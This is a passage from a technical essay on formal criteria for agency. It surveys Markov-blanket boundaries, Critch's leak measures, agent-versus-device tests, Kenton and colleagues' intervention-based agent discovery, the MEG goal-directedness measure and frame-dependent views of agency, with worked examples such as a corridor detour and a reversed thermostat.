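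A Markov blanket defined on fixed variables works for something that stays still or moves along a predictable path, such as a pebble on a shelf, but it fails for nearly everything we would call an agent. This failure can't serve as a test for agency, because the blanket also fails for a pebble tumbling unpredictably in the waves on a beach.

John Wentworth replied that Demski's idea of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that, once known, makes the inside independent of the outside. It can be calculated from the whole grid and need not be a set of the model's original variables. For example, the sugar concentration at the bacterium's surface is well defined wherever the bacterium is.

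Wentworth then objected to his own proposal on the grounds that someone who knows which quantities form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, saying that one can know that the temperature and lighting of a person's skin belong to a blanket without knowing where the person is. Still, defining "the bacterium's surface" requires some way of recognising a bacterium in the grid. Demski's original argument had included the similar point that nobody needs a blanket to find an agent in a model that already has a variable for it.

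Demski accepted Wentworth's main point and withdrew the general conclusion. He added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. Wentworth still thought that the boundaries of agents are basically Markov blankets, but he agreed that the simplest account leaves out something about where the agent is.

Demski had not solved how to recover inputs and outputs. In the original grid, it is clear what adding sugar to a particular cell would do, but it is less clear what it means to raise the sugar concentration at the bacterium's surface. One could add sugar to the water around the bacterium or move the bacterium to a sweeter part of the grid. Both give the new variable the same value, but only adding sugar also feeds the bacterium's neighbours. Another participant suggested building a second, higher-level causal model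 in which every change corresponds consistently to changes in the grid. This might work, but a blanket alone doesn't guarantee that such a model exists, so someone would have to show that it does for the system in question.

### Measuring leaks in a boundary

Demski's argument was mainly a response to Andrew Critch, who wanted a definition of boundaries that keeps inputs and outputs apart. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the state of the world into four parts: the environment E, the viscera V (everything inside the system), and the boundary's passive part P and active part A. One can interpret P as perceptions, which the environment mainly controls, and A as actions, which the viscera mainly control. These parts are functions of the whole world's state and need not be fixed regions of space, so in principle they can follow a moving organism.

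Critch doesn't require the separation to be perfect. He measures how much information bypasses the proper channels from one step to the next. Writing V′ for the viscera at the next step, and so on, the two leaks are

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

I stands for conditional mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another to someone who already knows the variables after the bar. Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next internal state and action beyond what the system's present viscera and boundary reveal. If both leaks are zero, influence passes inwards only through P and outwards only through A. Critch calls the general case an approximate directed Markov blanket.

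Suppose a toxin is present in the water at random half the time, and nothing about the cell's current state shows whether it is there. When the toxin is present, it has a one in ten chance of crossing the membrane without affecting any receptor. Infiltration is then about 0.05 bits per step. It would be zero if the toxin never got in, and 1 bit if it always did.

Critch allows infiltration over a longer period to be summarized as either the average or the maximum across its steps. If a membrane keeps the toxin out for 99 steps and certainly lets it in on the hundredth, its average infiltration is 0.01 bits and its maximum is 1 bit. A biologist might use the average to study a cell's ordinary life and the maximum to learn whether anything could kill it.

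Scott Garrabrant liked the general approach but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. When someone presses a hand against a wall, for example, the muscles and the wall both determine the shape of the skin. Critch suggested calculating how much each side controls each feature of the boundary, then assigning the feature to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant replied that the resulting categories may not be natural.

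Like the free energy lemma, the measures also treat inside and outside symmetrically. Swapping the viscera with the environment, and the active boundary with the passive one, turns infiltration into exfiltration.

### A rock with a clear edge

Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that preserve its boundary and its ability to make decisions, which might seem to exclude rocks. He defines a decision rule as any function from the present state of the viscera and boundary to probabilities for the next state of the viscera and the next action. The system meets the condition over some period if the rule continues to predict it well.

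But a rock can satisfy this too. The rule could be "keep the same shape, and pass on heat from the surface". It predicts the rock's next state accurately, and nothing the rock does makes the rule less accurate later. Critch mentions a more demanding rule, which updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem and picks actions with high expected utility, but he says the choice of rule isn't crucial to his definition. Requiring a rule of that kind would exclude the rock, but then the rule, rather than the blanket, would identify the agent. Critch avoids the word "agent" here because he thinks many living systems are not very agentic.

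The online essay *understanding agency through markov blankets* also uses the rock as an example, pointing out that its boundary is fairly clear and usually lasts much longer than a living thing's. A reader objected that a hammer blow would destroy the rock's blanket, whereas a person would be injured but still exist. This reply changes the criterion from having a boundary to surviving damage to it. But a puddle, which has no goals, survives a hammer blow better than either, because the water closes up again.

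A leaky boundary also doesn't show that something isn't an agent. Critch describes two single-celled paramecia that open their boundaries to each other to exchange DNA. He doesn't count this as a violation of either boundary, because each paramecium opens up according to its own decision rule. During the exchange, each one's infiltration should be far higher than a rock's, but a paramecium, unlike a rock, opens its own boundary.

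## Tests that compare an agent's behaviour with a descending process

A clear boundary between a system and its surroundings doesn't show whether the system is pursuing anything. Researchers outside the free energy literature have proposed tests based on behaviour. Some compare how well a goal and a mechanical rule predict what a system does. Others change the effects of the system's actions and check whether it adapts.

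### Agents and devices

Many of these tests develop an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several stances an observer can take towards a system. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which makes sense as long as doing so helps predict what the system will do.

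*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a method for calculating the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device description maps the system's past inputs and actions directly to its next action. An agent description states a goal and derives the actions that would best achieve it. The observer starts with even odds, calculates how probable the observed actions are under each set of descriptions, and updates the odds using Bayes' rule.

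One test compared two sets of descriptions of a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the first set, the triangle is a device that chooses each move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which gives 24 combinations and about 280 trillion possible rules. In the second, it is an agent that takes the shortest route to one of the balloons. Both sets allow for mistakes. The table gives the surprisal of the triangle's moves under each set, and lower surprisal means a better explanation.

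| What the triangle did | Surprisal as a device | Surprisal as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e, so the straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The random walk fits neither description well, but the test has no third option and gives the triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device.

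The result can depend heavily on which descriptions the observer considers. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Removing that option raises the agent's surprisal to 92.1 and shifts the odds from hundreds of trillions to 1 in favour of an agent to about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device.

The result also depends on the prior probability given to each description. One standard method halves this probability for every extra bit of the description's length. An observer can then turn any agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out actions from goals, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of that program. If the observer also penalises long computations, the penalty counts a device's running time but not an agent's planning,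 and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest squaring the agents' prior probabilities to compensate. For a goal that takes 20 bits to describe, this lowers the odds of an agent by a factor of about a million.

Such choices decide borderline cases like the thermostat, which Dennett considered the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat could be classified either way, because "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. They think the intentional stance suits the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, much better. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but saying that it wants to win is far shorter than listing its weights. A test of this kind can therefore classify a system as an agent even if the system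 doesn't plan.

### A four-step detour

The following example is original, and it shows when a comparison of this kind can pick out a planner. A goal lies one step beyond the closed end of a corridor, and a system starts at that end. The other end is open, four steps away, and a path leads from there round the outside to the goal. Perhaps the system is a local descender, which prefers whichever step reduces its straight-line distance to the goal. Or perhaps it is a planner, which prefers whichever step lies on the shortest route. Either way, it takes its preferred step with probability 0.9 and the opposite one with probability 0.1. (A step into the wall leaves it where it is.)

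On open ground, the planner and the local descender always prefer the same step. Any given path is equally likely for both, so observing their paths there cannot distinguish them. In the corridor, they prefer different steps. A planner takes four steps in a row away from the goal and reaches the open end with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, while a local descender does so with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. That path is therefore 6,561 times as likely for a planner. In James's example, the iron filings pressed against the card behave like the local descender, and Romeo behaves like the planner.

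These odds compare only two hypotheses. A device with the rule "after hitting a wall, turn round and keep going" would be as likely as the planner to take the same four steps, and some of Orseau and colleagues' devices have rules of this kind. An observer would need a corridor where turning round was a mistake to tell that device from the planner.

### The slope that a planner descends

Even overwhelming evidence for a planner doesn't rule out a descending process. The cost-to-go of a state x, written J(x), is the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from there. Bellman's equation defines it in one line:

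J(x) = the minimum over actions u of [c(x, u) + J(x′)],

where c(x, u) is the cost of taking action u and x′ is the state it leads to. In words, the cost from here is the cost of the best next step plus the cost from wherever that step leads. At the goal, J is zero. If every step costs 1, J is simply the length of the shortest route.

Suppose the path from the open end of the corridor to the goal takes ten steps. During the detour, the system's straight-line distance to the goal rises from 1 to 5, while its cost-to-go, J, falls from 14 to 10. A planner that never made mistakes would lower J by one at every step. A planner that takes the wrong step one time in ten still lowers J by about 0.8 per step on average, so it meets the definition of a process that descends J.

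Orseau and colleagues use the same recursion, with rewards in place of costs, to work out what their agents should do. Their comparison can find which slope a system follows, but it can't show that an agent follows none. Descent doesn't identify a system as a device either, since the agent in this experiment was descending on its way to a balloon. The triangle that ran in circles was a device, but it wasn't descending, because it kept returning to the same squares and no function of its position could fall at every step of a closed loop.

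The local descender and the planner get their slopes from different sources, which suggests another test. Suppose someone opens the closed end of the corridor while the planner is on its way out. Straight-line distances stay the same, but the cost-to-go at that end drops from 14 to 1. A planner that has information about the change turns round. A system that had stored the old value of J for every square would behave identically to the planner until the wall moved, but would then carry on out of the corridor.

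### Changing the effects of an action

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base a definition on this sort of change. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the system observes.)

In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. The procedure for finding the agent is as follows:

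1. List the ordinary variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Give each one a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the cheese's usual place.
2. Take the variables two at a time. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
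3. Test each arrow between two mechanisms by cutting links. Call the arrow terminal if the response survives when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything else, and disappears when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects anything else.
4. Label the variable at the start of a terminal arrow as a utility and the variable at its end as a decision.

If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse learns to go left. It would stop adapting if its choice didn't affect where it ended up, so the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule is terminal. The mouse also adapts to a change in the ice, but only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Its position is therefore only a means of getting the cheese.

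The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for example over many trials. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

They think this improves on Orseau and colleagues' test, which is based only on a system's actual behaviour. A rock that is exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as any agent could. But the rock doesn't adapt if someone widens the pipe, so the procedure doesn't classify it as an agent.

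Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

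This classification almost reverses the intuitive one. Training, which is usually a form of gradient descent, counts as an agent, while a trained network that compares moves in a game may not. Natural selection would presumably count too, because if swimming towards oxygen began to kill bacteria, a lineage would change over the generations, even though a single bacterium might keep swimming towards oxygen and die.

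A modified thermostat shows that the adaptation itself can consist of gradient descent. Every hour, it applies a correction of −k times the room's deviation d from 20 degrees. The correction changes the temperature by h times its size, where h is 1 for a normal heater and −1 for a reversed one. The next deviation is then

d′ = (1 − hk)d.

With k = 0.5, the deviation halves every hour, but after a reversal it grows by half. Suppose the thermostat also has a part that tries slightly larger and smaller values of k, estimates the slope of (1 − hk)², and lowers k by a quarter of that slope. After the reversal, k goes from 0.5 to −0.25, −0.63 and −0.81, approaching −1, where the thermostat removes each deviation within an hour. This thermostat changes its policy because its actions have different effects, so it counts as an agent without any help from its designers, even though it only descends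 two slopes instead of one.

Water in a flooded, forked pipe may pass the test. If only the left branch leads to a drain, the water goes left, and if a plumber moves the drain to the right branch, the water goes right. If both branches drain equally well, it divides evenly, whether they drain quickly or slowly. The procedure would then seem to label how the water divides as a decision and the outflow as its utility. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that only decisions respond in this way, and they warn that the procedure can give false positives when their stronger assumptions fail.

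### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent in the pipe if we treat the drain's position as an ordinary cause of the flow instead of a mechanism. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object more generally that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the procedure can find an agent in one drawing of a causal model and none in an equivalent drawing.

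They replace the yes-or-no test with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Take a possible goal and give each outcome a utility. For each level of success, find the behaviour that achieves it on average but is otherwise as random as possible. When a system makes a single choice among n actions, these behaviours have the form

P(action) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action).

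The number β represents competence. At zero the system chooses at random, and as β grows its choices become nearly perfect. MEG takes the value of β that best predicts what the system actually does and measures how much better it predicts than a random guess:

MEG = average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/n)].

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A goal that the mouse can't influence always scores zero.

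A marble can get the same score as the mouse. Suppose someone tilts a trembling tray to the left or right at random, and the marble rolls to the lower side 80 per cent of the time. The tilt corresponds to the cheese's position, the marble's side to the mouse's movement, and a low resting place to getting the cheese, so the marble also scores 0.19. The match extends beyond cases with two options, because a marble at thermal equilibrium has a stationary density proportional to e^(−V/Γ), which is exactly what MEG predicts for a system that prefers to be low, with β = 1/Γ.

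MEG also scores a system that reliably defeats a goal as highly as one that reliably achieves it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, and a thermostat with its heater connected backwards could score as well as a working one for the goal of reaching 20 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they note that one could give these systems negative scores.

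They tested the measure in a small simulated world where a program tries to reach a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. The more often the program acted at random, the closer its score came to zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of an optimal program fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more behaviours would now succeed and success was weaker evidence of a goal. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour. For a program that acted at random one time in ten, the highest-scoring goal they found scored 26.1, while the reward that the programmers had built into the simulation scored 2.4.

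The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the goal, so even a motionless pebble could get it. A system that pursues an outcome the observer didn't measure may score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides.

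One of their theorems also limits what MEG can show about how far ahead an agent plans. If today's actions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, a system must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Someone who saves a cup of milk for next week will therefore score at least as high for the goal of having a full cup tomorrow. To find out how far ahead she was planning, an experimenter would have to change the link between tomorrow and next week, for example by telling her that the milk will spoil. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues may help separate true goals from spurious ones.

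### When an internal state can count as a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, instead ask when one can consistently describe a system's internal states as beliefs. An interpretation consists of a model of how hidden causes produce the system's inputs and an interpretation map, which assigns a belief about those causes to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system into a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

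One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. We can interpret it as working out which way a coin is biased. Suppose the coin comes up heads either two times in three or one time in three, and let a reading of n stand for odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the coin favours heads. Each head doubles the odds and adds one to the reading, so the interpretation is consistent. It is equally consistent to suppose that the coin comes up heads either three times in four or one time in four, and that a reading of n stands for odds of 3ⁿ to 1. A reading of 2 then means 80 per cent confidence on the first interpretation and 90 per cent on the second, and nothing inside the counter supports one over the other.

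The beliefs can also be false, because a consistent interpretation depends only on how the system responds to its inputs. The coin might really be fair, or there might be no coin. Virgo and colleagues see this separation between the beliefs and the actual environment as an advantage over the free energy principle, which appears to derive the system's model from the real dynamics of the system and its surroundings.

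Every system has a trivial interpretation, in which the model contains a single hypothesis and the belief never changes. A system with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If an input that the model allows could take the system from its present state to any other, every state would have to represent the same belief, because Bayes' rule gives only one posterior for that input.

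This condition excludes some systems. If it also holds for continuous states, the bead that satisfied the free energy lemma has only trivial interpretations, because random kicks can move the bead from any position to any other. But a brain with noise in every part would also have only trivial interpretations, while the counter on a turnstile could qualify. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, which might suit brains better. With an approximate standard, as with approximate Markov blankets, somebody would have to decide how much error to allow.

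A counter that makes inferences doesn't try to achieve anything, so Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They require the system's states to encode consistent beliefs about the hidden states, and its actions to be optimal given those beliefs and the goal. One can check this for a proposed goal and model without asking whether the intentional stance predicts better than the physical one.

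### Goals that fit every system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) examines which beliefs and goals fit a system's outward behaviour. It represents beliefs and goals together as an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal the system can't see. An observer may attribute this environment to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success in it. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the full mathematics.

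Every system has at least one such interpretation. If success never comes whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. To exclude this trivial case, one could require the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that exactly the deterministic systems can meet this requirement. A pebble can meet it, for example in an environment where success may come at any time but only to something that has never moved, whereas a bacterium that tumbles at random can't. The requirement therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones, rather than goal-directed agents from gradient-descending processes.

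The result assumes unlimited memory. A driver who wants the second exit, but can't remember whether he has passed the first, will always fail if he follows a fixed rule. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the second a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal behaviour for a system with limited memory.

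Different combinations of goal and beliefs can fit the same behaviour, even where each combination determines a single behaviour. McGregor and colleagues see this as a strength of their approach, because they think an observer can choose among several ways of taking the intentional stance.

The beliefs that an observer may attribute to a system can depend on the goal. Suppose a visitor wants to ring a bell that she can't hear, and exactly one of two buttons works, with equal chances for each. She learns nothing about whether the left button works by pressing it, but she should press the right one next because pressing the left one again wouldn't make success more likely. An observer may interpret her as believing that the left button failed. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, in which a system updates its beliefs on what it observes and on the assumption that it hasn't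 yet succeeded. An observer may also interpret the same behaviour as that of someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, find it counterintuitive that broad formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. McGregor and colleagues want a theory that explains in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, but leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

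### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use results from reinforcement learning to argue that whether a system has agency depends on the observer's choice of reference frame, so no test can avoid relying on that choice. They start from a definition by Barandiaran and others that requires several properties at once, including normativity (having a standard of success or failure) and adaptivity, but they expect their conclusion to hold however the debate over definitions ends.

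Their thermostat example, with the heater reversed, shows how the choice of frame could matter. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt over a single evening, but a larger system that includes the engineer who repairs it the next morning does. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge this kind of dependence, since the labels "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. If the model leaves out the real utility, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead.

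The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, because the actor follows the critic's estimates while the critic aims to make them accurate. In a coarser model of the same system, it finds one agent, which pursues reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate. But they evidently don't think the procedure is right about every model, because they treat it as a mistake when a person and a robot have the same utility and the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent.

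*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition, as well as efforts to find goals in a system's internal states, and recommends simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges.

Dependence on a frame doesn't by itself support that conclusion. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts. Similarly, whether a system adapts is an objective fact once we have specified the system, the change to its circumstances and the time it has to respond. But we have no rule for agency like the one physics has for converting speeds between frames, so someone who watches the thermostat for an evening and someone who watches it for a week have no agreed way to combine their answers. They can still agree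 on simpler facts, such as whether a system on its way out of the corridor turns round when someone opens the closed end.
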